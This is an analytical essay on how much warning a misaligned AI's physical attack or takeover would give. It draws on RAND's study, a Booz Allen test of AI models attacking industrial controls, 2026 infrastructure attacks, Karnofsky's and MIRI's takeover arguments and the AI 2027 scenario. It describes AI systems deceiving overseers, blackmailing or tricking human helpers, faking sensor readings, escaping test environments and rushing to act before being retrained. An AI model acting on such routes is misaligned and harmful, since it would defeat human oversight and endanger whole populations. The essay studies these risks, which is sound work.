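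The first atomic bombs offer evidence for both sides. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever testing a complete one, because its designers trusted their calculations and smaller experiments. They were less confident in the plutonium design, so they tested it once in New Mexico before it was used. Theory thus reduced the need for full tests. But neither bomb could be built until enormous plants had made the material for it, and better theory could have done little to shorten that work.

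An AI could also run its experiments in other people's laboratories. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that many people already ask AI which experiments to run, and found it easy to imagine a smarter system tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that an AI might use an automated biological laboratory and not need such a person. Either approach would save the time needed to build a laboratory, but the AI would still need time to run the tests, which are the main subject of Xing's objection.

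People at RAND emphasise different obstacles to building biological weapons. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Jeff Alstott named the resurrection of smallpox as a risk that keeps him up at night, and said that the barriers to biological weapons have historically been information and knowledge. AI is good at supplying both. But a 2025 RAND report, cited by The Straits Times, found that turning AI-generated knowledge into a working weapon still requires specialised expertise and physical laboratory work. The two views are compatible if the missing expertise belongs to people whom an AI could hire or fool. In that case, the preparation time depends less on how fast the AI can do science than on how soon it finds someone with the right skills who will do the work without asking what it is for.

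### How long human programmes have taken

No AI has tried to assemble the means for a large physical attack, so the best comparisons are human programmes, which vary greatly in speed.

| Programme | Started | Reached its result | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's nuclear weapons | January 1972 | late 1980s | about 15 years | probably able to assemble a bomb |
| The Manhattan Project | August 1942 | July 1945 | 35 months | first nuclear test, with two bombs used in August |
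| Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons | 1990 | March 1995 | about 5 years | attack on the Tokyo subway that killed 13 people |
| Ukraine's wartime drones | February 2022 | end of 2024 | 34 months | about 1.5 million small attack drones bought in a year |

Pakistan took about five times as long as the United States to build a nuclear bomb, even though it already knew that one was possible. Pakistan was a poor country working in secret, and other governments tried to deny it equipment. The Manhattan Project could draw on the richest economy in the world, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and spent most of its money on the plants that made nuclear material. A misaligned AI might have better scientists than either country, but it would be more like Pakistan in needing secrecy and lacking legal authority.

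Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, may be a closer comparison, because it had no state behind it. It had money, thousands of followers and some trained scientists. Its biological attacks failed, and it turned to chemical weapons. After five years it could kill people in a crowded subway but was still far from being able to threaten the Japanese state. An AI would probably make fewer scientific mistakes than the cult, so five years is a weak guide to how long an AI would need. The case is better evidence that money and determination don't make up for a lack of practical skill.

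Ukraine shows how fast production can grow when the design exists and the parts are for sale. It had only a few drone makers before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. In December 2023 President Zelensky set a target of a million drones for the following year, and in 2024 the defence ministry bought about 1.5 million small drones of the kind a pilot steers through an onboard camera. In March 2025 the ministry announced plans to buy about 4.5 million that year, which would triple its purchases, equivalent to doubling them about every seven and a half months.

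An AI couldn't simply copy this. Ukrainian firms bought many of their components from Chinese factories that already made them in huge numbers, and they sold openly to a government that was eager to buy. Soldiers reported what worked, so designers could improve the next batch quickly. An AI would need a cover story for orders of that size and wouldn't have soldiers testing its drones. Even 1.5 million drones a year didn't drive out the Russian army, although Russia had its own drones and jamming equipment, which most civilian populations don't.

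The cases suggest that preparation time depends mostly on what the attacker has to make. If it can assemble its weapons from ordinary parts, one to three years seems plausible. If it needs a new industry or a restricted material, a superpower with everything in its favour took about three years at best, and a covert attacker should expect to take longer. These times would be shorter if robots could do the building, and they hardly apply to an AI that gets people to hand over weapons they already have.

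### Taking control needs less

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory accepts much of this but argues that RAND answered the wrong question. It says that people who seize power seldom kill all their subjects and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. An AI could combine force with persuasion by manipulating what people read and believe. It could also steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever work remained. The Observatory also objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known threats.

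A reader commented that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. Another thought the argument should have started with an example of a strategy the team had missed. The second complaint is partly fair, but the point about control doesn't require an unknown weapon and changes how we should read RAND's list of requirements.

Two of the four requirements, persuasion and control over important systems, would help an AI to take power. It could acquire the other two afterwards. People who had lost control might keep maintaining the machines for decades while the AI built robots to replace them. The AI might not need extinction as an objective, because with enough industry it could destroy the conditions for human life as a side effect of another project, much as people have wiped out species by clearing land. So extinction may take a long time to bring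 about and still come without useful warning, if most of that time passes after people have lost the ability to respond.

The Observatory's own example supports its case less well on timing. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after five days of fighting, the day after the bombing of Rotterdam. But Germany had spent years building the army and air force that made the threat credible, and had announced its rearmament in 1935. Under the warning claim, an AI would likewise need long preparation before a short strike.

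But taking power doesn't always require an army of one's own. Stalin became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922 and had defeated every major rival by the end of 1929. He used appointments and alliances inside a state that other people had built. An AI that rose in a similar way would have to build almost nothing, though it might still need years to win people's trust.

A commenter on the reply points out that an AI in control would be in no hurry to cause extinction, since it would have billions of years. Until its control is secure, however, an AI has reason to hurry, because its developers may retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and another AI may get ahead of it. An AI that expected to lose its goals next month might prefer a plan with a poor chance of success to no plan. Defenders could then face an attack that came earlier than the yardsticks suggest but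 was less well prepared.

### How much of the RAND finding survives

The finding is strongest for an AI that starts with no control over physical systems and wants to kill everyone by its own means. Geoengineering would require production on a vast scale, and an AI that caused a pandemic would have to reach the survivors while its own power supply was failing. Both difficulties would remain even if the AI were more intelligent than the team assumed, although better robots would reduce the second.

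It shows less about pathogens than the headlines about it suggest, because the team left that question open. Needing capable robots or human help is also less of a barrier than it sounds. The Observatory thinks such robots may not be far off, and an AI that can hire people may not need them. The disagreement here is over whether an AI could get enough skilled help without any of the helpers understanding what they were part of, which nobody has shown either way.

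The study offers little guidance on loss of control, which RAND has treated separately. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments and developers to build strong safety cultures and to design systems securely from the start. These are steps to take before an incident, which makes sense if the warning could be short.

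All the preparation times above also assume that the AI starts with nothing. A Lancet commission on global threats to health considered loss of control especially dangerous if AI systems gain access to financial networks, key infrastructure or physical tools, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. When people grant such access for their own convenience, an attacker no longer has to spend months or years acquiring it.

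## The case that the physical means will already be in place

The warning claim depends on the assumption that an AI attacker would have to build most of what it needs, but human attackers often use what other people have built. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used commercial airliners. Their plot still took more than two years, because al-Qaeda had to choose the attackers, get them into the United States and pay for some of them to learn to fly. So an attacker that uses existing means doesn't need time to build them, but may still need a long time for other preparations.

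An AI might shorten that remaining time too. It could take over machines through computer networks, persuade or pay people to act for it, or wait for people to put it in charge of machines. In the extreme case, it would need only days of preparation, and most of that preparation would look like ordinary work.

How much time the AI saves depends on what it still lacks. The AI in an earlier example needed a robot factory that takes 20 months to build and a laboratory that takes 14, and could work on both at once. If it broke into a finished laboratory on the first day, it would still wait 20 months for the factory. If somebody also put it in charge of a finished factory, it would be ready immediately. The argument is strong for an outcome that needs only things that already exist, and much weaker if even one thing that takes long to build is missing.

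### Equipment already connected to networks

In October 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting company that works on cyber defence, published the results of a test of whether AI models could take over industrial machinery. The test used an isolated laboratory in Virginia that stood in for a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the laboratory contained hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The operators told the models which parts of the network to work in but gave them no technical documents about the equipment.

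The models met all eight objectives the company had set. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to go from breaching the edge of the network to acting inside the zone that controls the machinery. In another, the models found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Help Net Security notes that the models mostly did things a skilled engineer could have done, but a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

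The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* treats this as an essential limit on the evidence, since nobody tested an autonomous attack on a working factory. But the test imposed this rule, and a hostile AI wouldn't follow it. Without the pauses the models might have been even faster, although the people approving each step may also have prevented mistakes that would have exposed an attacker.

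Firewalls and barriers between parts of the network slowed the models down, and in one run a setting on the equipment itself stopped them from starting a motor remotely, but the models often found another way. One model also worked out that it could send commands to machines while showing the human operators false readings. Eurasia Review points out that the model only inferred this and didn't deceive a real operator. In a real attack, false readings could delay repairs, because people can't start them until they know that something is wrong.

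Outside the laboratory, AI has identified a possible route to industrial controls during an intrusion. Help Net Security cites a May 2026 report by Dragos, an industrial security company, about an attacker who used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, in an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations. The AI picked out a water-sector system as the possible route, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

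Other attackers did reach such controls in 2026, though nobody has publicly attributed their attacks to AI. On the night of 11 October, refrigeration equipment at about 700 French food-retail sites began to heat up instead of cooling. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* reports at least 15 fires and tens of millions of euros in lost food. The attackers also interfered with some small French hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

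Water utilities in at least seven American states reported similar incidents in the last days of July, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CISA, the American government's cyber security agency, said some places had to tell residents to boil their water. In the same month, attackers stopped a British gas-turbine plant. The minister responsible described it as a small-scale generator, and Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports no noticeable effect on the national electricity supply.

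Most of the known recovery times were short. They come from The Bond Buyer's *municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks* for Braham, Fortune (2026) for Plymouth, a City of Maple Plain press release (2026), and The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* for a shop in Normandy.

| Place | What the attack affected | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
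| Braham, Minnesota (1,700 people) | well pump and water plant | an hour and a half |
| Intermarché supermarket, Normandy | freezers and cold rooms, some heating to 40°C or more | equipment ran again the same day, restocking took nearly a week |
| Plymouth, Minnesota (80,000 people) | communications between parts of the water system | about a day |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | parts of the drinking water system | two days until the city ended its state of emergency |
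| British gas-turbine plant | electricity generation | four days |

In a more pessimistic commentary for POWER, Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, contrasts the minutes an AI needs to exploit a flaw with the months infrastructure companies take to recover. But those months include the time it takes to discover the intrusion, and operators would not need months to notice that a pump had stopped. The recovery time of months would apply to an AI that stayed hidden inside many systems and waited.

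### Why disruption is not control

None of these attackers gained control of what they attacked. They could warm a freezer, but the manager could still throw out the fish and order more. Braham's workers got the water flowing again by operating the pump themselves. To prevent that, an AI would have needed something at the pump, such as a robot or an armed helper, or a threat frightening enough to keep the workers at home.

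Seized equipment also needs supplies and repairs. A water plant uses up chemicals, and its pumps eventually fail. An AI that controls the plant through a network can't unload a lorry or change a bearing, so it depends on the people it is attacking to keep it running.

Scale could weaken the first of these replies. The attacks reported in TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reached fewer than one in a thousand of the country's public water systems, which number about 152,000 according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Suppose each damaged site needs half a day's work from a specialist crew and a country has 100 crews. They can repair 700 sites in three and a half days, but 70,000 sites would take them nearly a year. An AI that could run thousands of intrusions at once might get closer to 70,000 sites than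 a human group could. Places like Braham wouldn't have to wait for a crew, because their own staff can run the equipment by hand. The FBI and EPA found that the ability to switch to manual operation helped determine how badly a utility suffered, and they advise utilities to practise it.

An AI might also gain time from confusion over who was responsible for an attack. Refrigeration failures spread to several other European countries on 2 and 3 November, and on 4 November two pro-Russian groups claimed the attacks, as Lazzaroni reported in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* (2026). On 9 November, four weeks after the October attack, the French government blamed it on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. If an AI had carried out the attack, governments might have spent those weeks preparing to retaliate against a country that wasn't responsible.

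An AI could cause temporary disruption this way with very little preparation, and the 2026 attacks suggest that some of it would be easy. Lasting loss of human control is much harder to achieve through connected equipment alone, because the AI would have to keep people away from the machines and keep the machines working. It might try to do both through blackmail, by offering to restore power in return for obedience. Extinction looks out of reach unless the equipment includes weapons or a biological laboratory, and the RAND team doubted that even the world's whole nuclear arsenal would be enough to cause it.

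### People who do the physical work

An AI that can't do physical work itself, such as changing a bearing, could pay someone to do it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI systems could overpower humanity even if each were only about as capable as a skilled remote worker.

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, and Karnofsky says a later date would make the numbers larger. The copies could make money from research and financial trading, and use it to rent more computers.

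If all these systems turned against people together, their weak point would be the buildings they ran in, which people could shut down or attack. Karnofsky therefore expects them to look for a safe base. They could recruit human allies by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well after a takeover. The allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities might see only private property. The AI systems might also threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies. Or they might appear to work for their owners while using the owners' computers for their own plans.

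Karnofsky admits that being software would make things harder for the AI systems, and he expects some warning signs. But civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see that enough others will join them. AI systems might likewise behave well for years, with only scattered incidents, until they see that enough of them would act together.

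Human helpers would quickly give an AI its first workshop, but much of the plan comes after that. The base has to grow, and the AI systems there make weapons, build robots or break into most of the world's computers. Robots and weapons would still take time to make, unless the AI could also get existing ones through human helpers. Karnofsky's argument therefore weakens the warning claim less than it first seems to.

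Hired people can also report the plan. Suppose each helper who understands it has a 2% chance per year of going to the police. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 18% with 10 such helpers and 87% with 100. An AI would want to use few helpers or keep them from understanding what they were doing.

People can kill without knowing it. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought they were playing a prank for a television programme. But their part took a few seconds and needed no skill, and the North Korean agents who recruited them and supplied the poison knew the purpose. An AI could probably trick someone into delivering a parcel. Tricking an experienced microbiologist through months of laboratory work would be harder, because each step would give them more reason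 to wonder what the work was for.

Large projects can nevertheless hide their purpose from most of their workers. Most of the people at the Manhattan Project's plants didn't know they were making material for a bomb. A leak also doesn't help defenders if it reaches only people who won't warn them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who knew about the bomb, passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, and the project carried on undisturbed.

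An AI could easily cause temporary disruption through people it deceived or paid. For lasting control, it would need many more helpers, or a few in very powerful positions, for years. That would make secrecy harder, although an AI with enough supporters might no longer need secrecy, as Stalin's rise shows. An AI might also use one skilled person to start a pandemic, but if it still depended on people to maintain it, it would be killing its own workforce. Relying on human helpers alone is therefore a poor way to cause human extinction if the AI wants to survive.

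### Machines that people hand over

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as its author's personal view, argues that companies and governments will give an AI control of important systems because it does the work better, so it wouldn't have to hack anything or bribe anyone. In 2016, Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Once savings like that become normal, a company that refuses them falls behind its competitors.

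The essay then argues that the first AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably already be running a good part of the economy by the time it became dangerous. Customers want the most capable system they can afford, and AI also makes it cheaper to switch between systems. An AI that powerful would, by definition, be among the most capable available.

The essay then considers whether people would supervise the AI closely. It imagines two investment firms with equally good AI advisers. One firm studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its adviser blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. An AI clever enough to be useful will also make some plans that people can't follow, much as a novice can't explain a chess grandmaster's move, so anyone who insists on understanding every step would lose most of the benefit.

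MIRI's essay calls switching the AI off a "fabricated option", meaning one that exists on paper but that nobody could carry out in practice. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. Shutting down AI worldwide would require rival governments to agree about a threat that many people would dispute. It would also lead to deaths. If a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it, removing the AI would mean 100 more deaths a week.

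The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that competition always rewards the least cautious. A trading firm can soon see whether its adviser makes money, and the adviser's mistakes rarely kill anyone. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit even though autopilots can handle most of a flight. The second salary doesn't put an airline out of business, because its competitors have to pay it too. Governments could similarly limit what AI systems may control. They could let an AI design a factory but not run one, or require every robot to have a switch that no software can override. The RAND team found that safeguards still keep AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

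The events of 2026 offer a little evidence for both sides. Braham took its water system off the internet after the attack and plans to run it by hand for the foreseeable future, although that takes more staff time. So people do sometimes go back to manual work, but this was only one small town's water system, and the change came after the harm. In France, the maker of the affected refrigeration controllers had long advised supermarkets to replace them, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), and hundreds of shops were still using them in October. If owners are that slow to replace equipment with a known weakness, they may be even slower to give up an AI that makes them money and has never harmed them.

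### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for a voluntary handover. It follows an American company called OpenBrain and has two endings, which diverge when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that its most advanced model is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the people in charge keep using the model because a Chinese competitor is only months behind.

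| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | safety researchers conclude that OpenBrain's newest model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped |
| March 2027 | an AI writes software better than the best human programmers |
| October 2027 | an oversight committee decides to keep using the model that researchers suspect |
| 2028 | the United States and China create special zones where AI systems direct the rapid production of robots |
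| 2029 | the two countries make a peace deal, and the AI systems on both sides secretly use it to serve their own goals |
| mid-2030 | the AI releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down survivors |

Almost three years pass between the committee's decision and the attack, about as long as the Manhattan Project took. Governments know about the robots and approve them, partly out of fear of each other. The AI therefore has a long time to prepare, but there is almost no warning, because nobody with the power to respond believes the robots are a threat until the killing starts.

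By early December 2026 none of these dates had arrived. The scenario's writers considered their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, so events could so far test only the more cautious part. Computer intrusion by AI has advanced at least as fast as the scenario predicted. Simonovich describes incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into several companies while pursuing other goals. The researchers in the scenario worry about a model surviving as a fugitive, which is harder. The zones for robot production have no real counterpart yet, but the scenario has none before 2028.

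The story depends on the AI deceiving its overseers for years without a serious mistake, and on each proposal to slow down failing because of rivalry with China. In the other ending, the committee makes the opposite choice in October 2027, and OpenBrain's researchers build systems they can control. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has objected that the scenario leaves people too defenceless.

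Handover is the only one of these routes that could plausibly lead to all three outcomes by itself. An AI that runs the power grid can cause a blackout, and one that also runs the police and the army would be very hard to remove. If people let it become self-sufficient, it could survive their extinction. But people would have to approve this over several years, and they could refuse at any point without proving that the AI was hostile. A country that refused would be worse off immediately, though, while its rivals might carry on. A regulator can make all competing airlines hire a second pilot, but no regulator has that power over both the United States and China.

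## How long damage lasts: evidence from wars, power grids and gas plants

The harm from a misaligned AI's attack would depend partly on how long the damage lasted. Theory suggests that destroying is faster than rebuilding, and recent attacks on energy systems and records from the Second World War help show how much faster.

Repairing an asset can take much longer than restoring the service it provided. In April 2013, gunmen fired at the Metcalf electricity substation in California for about 19 minutes and disabled 17 transformers. The utility took 27 days to get the substation working again, roughly 2,000 times as long as the shooting lasted. But it rerouted electricity around the site and asked other power stations to produce more, which avoided a major blackout, and most customers never lost power.

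### The missile strikes on Ras Laffan

Ras Laffan in Qatar is the world's largest export plant for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Iranian missiles hit the plant on 18 and 19 March 2026, during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026), the missiles damaged two of its 14 liquefaction units, which together could make 12.8 million tonnes a year, about 17% of Qatar's export capacity. The state company QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years and to lose about $20 billion a year in revenue.

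Saad al-Kaabi, Qatar's energy minister and the head of QatarEnergy, first estimated that repairs would take three to five years. On 5 December he said they would take three, with production resuming between the middle and the end of 2029, Arab News reported. A restart in that period would come 39 to 45 months after the strikes, which is still within the original range. The new estimate is therefore only mildly good news, although Cabral (2026) presents it as good news in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*.

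The missiles also damaged Pearl, a plant run by Shell that turns natural gas into liquids such as base oils for engine lubricants. Al-Kaabi expected it to be offline for at least a year. Engineers finished the mechanical repairs in less than nine months, and by early December they were preparing to restart the plant within weeks.

| Damaged plant | Strike time | Repair time | Repair time divided by strike time |
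|---|---|---|---|
| Two LNG units | about 1 day | about 1,200 to 1,400 days (forecast) | 1,200 to 1,400 |
| Pearl gas-to-liquids plant | about 1 day | about 260 days to finish mechanical repairs | 260 |

The LNG units will take so long to repair partly because of a queue for parts. Only three companies make the large gas turbines that drive the main compressors, according to a Rystad Energy analysis cited in JPT's *$25 Billion in Middle East War Damage To Disrupt Energy Supply Chains* (2026). At the start of 2026 those companies already had a backlog of two to four years, partly because data centres needed electricity. Few contractors can do the work. The two units originally cost $26 billion to build, according to The Maritime Executive's *Damage to World's Largest LNG Plant Could Take 3-5 Years to Fix* (2026).

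Maintenance teams were already at Saudi Arabia's Ras Tanura refinery for planned work when debris from a drone attack fell on it, and they restarted the refinery quickly. The damage there was probably also lighter, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helped to have the teams on site.

### What the ratio leaves out

The repair time in days is more informative than the ratio of 1,200 to 1, because the ratio depends on how long the strike is assumed to last. The table allows a whole day. If all the damage came from impacts within a single hour, the ratio would be about 29,000 to 1, but the gas buyers would be no worse off.

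The ratio also leaves out the years Iran spent preparing. Iran fired its first ballistic missiles, obtained from Libya, at Iraq in 1985, then spent four decades developing an industry to make its own. Repairing Ras Laffan should take less than a tenth of that time. Iran used its missiles against many other targets, so it would be unfair to count the whole programme against one strike. But an attacker starting with no missiles would need some of those years too.

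New capacity will replace some of the lost gas before the repairs are complete. QatarEnergy expects to start the first of four new LNG units in the first half of 2027 and the other three later that year. Each should produce about 8 million tonnes a year, so any two could produce more than the two damaged units did. But QatarEnergy had planned the new units before the war and originally expected the first in 2026. Even with them, Qatar's capacity until 2029 will be 12.8 million tonnes a year lower than it would have been without the strikes.

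QatarEnergy is also finding gas elsewhere. Qatar Day's *Qatar's First North Field East LNG Train to Begin Production in 2027* (2026) reports that the company's share of Golden Pass, a new export plant in Texas, is 11 million tonnes a year, and that it recently bought about 7 million tonnes from other American producers. Golden Pass adds to the world's supply, but the purchases may only redirect gas that somebody else would have used. Scarcity also raises prices. In Asia, the price of LNG for prompt delivery rose by almost a third the day after the first strikes.

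Qatar lost most of its exports because ships could barely use the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, not because equipment was broken. Even the 12 undamaged units had almost no way to export their gas. Mills and Rashad's *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* reports that QatarEnergy was producing very little LNG in September. Al-Kaabi said the undamaged units could resume within a couple of weeks of the strait reopening, according to The Straits Times' *Qatar’s energy chief sees LNG expansion start-up in 2027* (2026).

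The closure therefore stopped far more gas than the missiles did, but only for as long as the danger to ships continued. The missile damage will last for years even if Iran never fires again. The closure also kept equipment for QatarEnergy's expansion from reaching Qatar. An attacker that can block deliveries can delay rebuilding without destroying anything else.

### Why large transformers take years to obtain

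Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, then lower it for customers. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually custom-build each one for a particular site. If an attack destroyed many of them, parts of a grid could stay out of service until replacements arrived.

That wait has grown much longer since 2020. The figures below are for the United States and come from POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026), Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026), and *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) by NIAC, a council of executives that advises the president on infrastructure.

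| Date | Time from order to delivery | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 50 weeks on average | NIAC |
| 2024 | about 120 weeks on average, 80 to 210 weeks for large units | NIAC |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks for power transformers, 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid | POWER |
| May 2026 | up to four years for high-capacity units | pv magazine |
| November 2026 | more than three years for some large units | Seattle DJC |

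Based on the table, two to four years is a reasonable estimate of the wait for a large unit, though staff at one American factory told NIAC's members that a new customer would have to wait five years. The table doesn't show whether waits have grown longer since 2025, because it mixes averages with the longest waits.

Demand for transformers has risen faster than output. American demand for those that connect power stations to the grid rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025. Factories have struggled to find skilled workers and the special steel for transformer cores, and custom designs make mass production difficult. Manufacturers also hesitated to expand because they had seen earlier booms end badly. New American plants from Siemens Energy and Hitachi Energy should open in 2027 and 2028.

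Much of the wait for a transformer is time spent in a queue, though. The average wait was about a year in 2021 and has since more than doubled, but transformers haven't become that much harder to build. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told POWER that there was no shortage and that a standard large unit could arrive 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings. He blames utilities for refusing to consider unfamiliar suppliers. As a broker, he has an interest in saying so, and POWER found the claim difficult to check, but his delivery estimate is close to the 2021 average.

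In an emergency, a government could move damaged utilities to the front of the queue for new transformers. This would help more if they needed only a few. Suppose factories can supply 300 suitable units a year. If an attack destroys 30, replacing them takes about five weeks of production, and the first units could arrive roughly as fast as a factory can make them. If an attack destroys 1,500, replacing them all takes five years, even if the factories fill no other orders.

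Spares can shorten the wait for a replacement transformer from years to days. In a 2012 test, American engineers moved three emergency transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. They had designed these units to be easy to move and install, which most large transformers are not. A spare with the wrong voltage or dimensions may be useless, so a utility with 15 spares could still have none that fits a particular site.

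NIAC recommended that utilities and manufacturers agree on more standard designs, and that the government support a reserve by acting as buyer of last resort. Refurbished units can also fill some gaps, and developers already use them while they wait for new equipment. These measures could let a grid restore service while factories catch up, though they don't speed up production.

### How quickly Ukraine restores electricity

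Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity system repeatedly since October 2022, and Ukrainian crews have often restored service quickly. After one of the largest attacks, in October 2025, more than 800,000 people in Kyiv had power back the next day, according to The Independent's *Power restored to 800,000 in Kyiv after major Russian strikes*.

They were still doing this on a huge scale a year later. The energy company DTEK reconnected more than 6.7 million households in October 2026, according to UA.News' *In October, DTEK restored power to more than 6.7 million households*, and nearly 8 million in November, a wartime record, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). The total of almost 15 million is about the number of households in the whole country before the invasion, but DTEK's figures cover only Kyiv and four regions, so many homes must have lost power more than once. The record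 number of reconnections is therefore evidence of very heavy attacks as well as fast repairs.

Power stations take much longer to repair than the lines and substations that connect homes. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Russian attacks damaged more than 9 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, equal to half of Ukraine's peak winter demand of 18 GW. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026) reports that more than 14,000 workers had restored 4 GW by early April. The energy ministry also says they restored 85% of "available" thermal capacity and 66% of hydropower. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with 4 GW out of 9 unless "available" excludes the worst-damaged units.

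| What Ukraine lost | How much it recovered |
|---|---|
| Electricity for more than 800,000 people in Kyiv, October 2025 | nearly all within a day |
| 9 GW of generating capacity, October 2025 to March 2026 | about 4 GW within six months |
| Thermal power stations' 23.5% share of electricity before the invasion | share down to about 5% by winter 2025–26 |

The last row comes from Euromaidan Press' *Lights on, economy limping* (2026), which also reports an estimate that rebuilding the whole energy sector would cost nearly $91 billion. All 15 thermal stations had been damaged or destroyed. Ukraine has kept most of the service going without getting most of those assets back.

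Ukraine coped with the damage partly by finding substitutes. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reports that over the winter the country raised its capacity to import electricity from 1.7 to 2.45 GW and added about 0.9 GW of small local generators, which are harder to destroy than one large station. More than 40 countries sent equipment. Energy companies also keep an emergency stock of parts so crews can start work without waiting for a delivery.

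Stocks can run down, though. In the period the ministry describes, its equipment hubs sent out 3,336 tonnes, almost twice the 1,713 tonnes they received from partners. The hubs can do this for a while if they have enough in storage, but some equipment takes up to a year to make. Maxim Timchenko, DTEK's chief executive, wanted the government to have a full list of critical equipment and the money for it by May, to leave enough time before the next winter.

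Ukraine's nuclear reactors made an even bigger difference. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, the nine units under Ukrainian control, with a capacity of about 7.8 GW, operated throughout the winter. Total generating capacity was only around 11 GW in January, so the reactors may have provided about 70% of it. Russia has struck equipment that connects the reactors to the grid but has refrained from destroying the reactors themselves, whereas a misaligned AI might destroy them.

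Even after service is restored, people can still lose power for part of the day. In January, Ukraine's available generation and imports together could cover only about three-quarters of peak demand. UA.News' *DTEK energy workers restored power to more than one million Ukrainian families* reports that rolling blackouts again affected most of the country on 13 November 2026. For the winter of 2026–27, the think tank DiXi Group forecasts a maximum shortfall of 2.57 GW if the weather is moderate and Russia destroys no further significant generating capacity. If attacks intensify, the group forecasts a shortfall of up to 5.67 GW, with shortages in 68% of hours instead of 8%, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*.

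Ukraine is good evidence that a prepared society can survive years of attacks on its infrastructure, but weaker evidence about an attack on every country at once, because nobody would then have spare generators to send and there might be no neighbour with electricity to sell.

### What Allied bombing did to German industry

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Germany repaired bomb damage faster and more ingeniously than the Allies had expected. The American government created the survey in November 1944 to study the results of the air war. Its staff inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, collected production records and questioned surviving leaders. *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987) reprints the summary of their findings.

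Factories in and around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which most machines with moving parts need. American bombers hit them on 17 August 1943, and output in September was 35% of its level before the raid. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October, so they didn't attack again for four months. Output had returned to its pre-raid level by autumn 1944, about a year after the first attack. Meanwhile the Germans used up stocks, spread production across more sites and redesigned equipment to use other bearings. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

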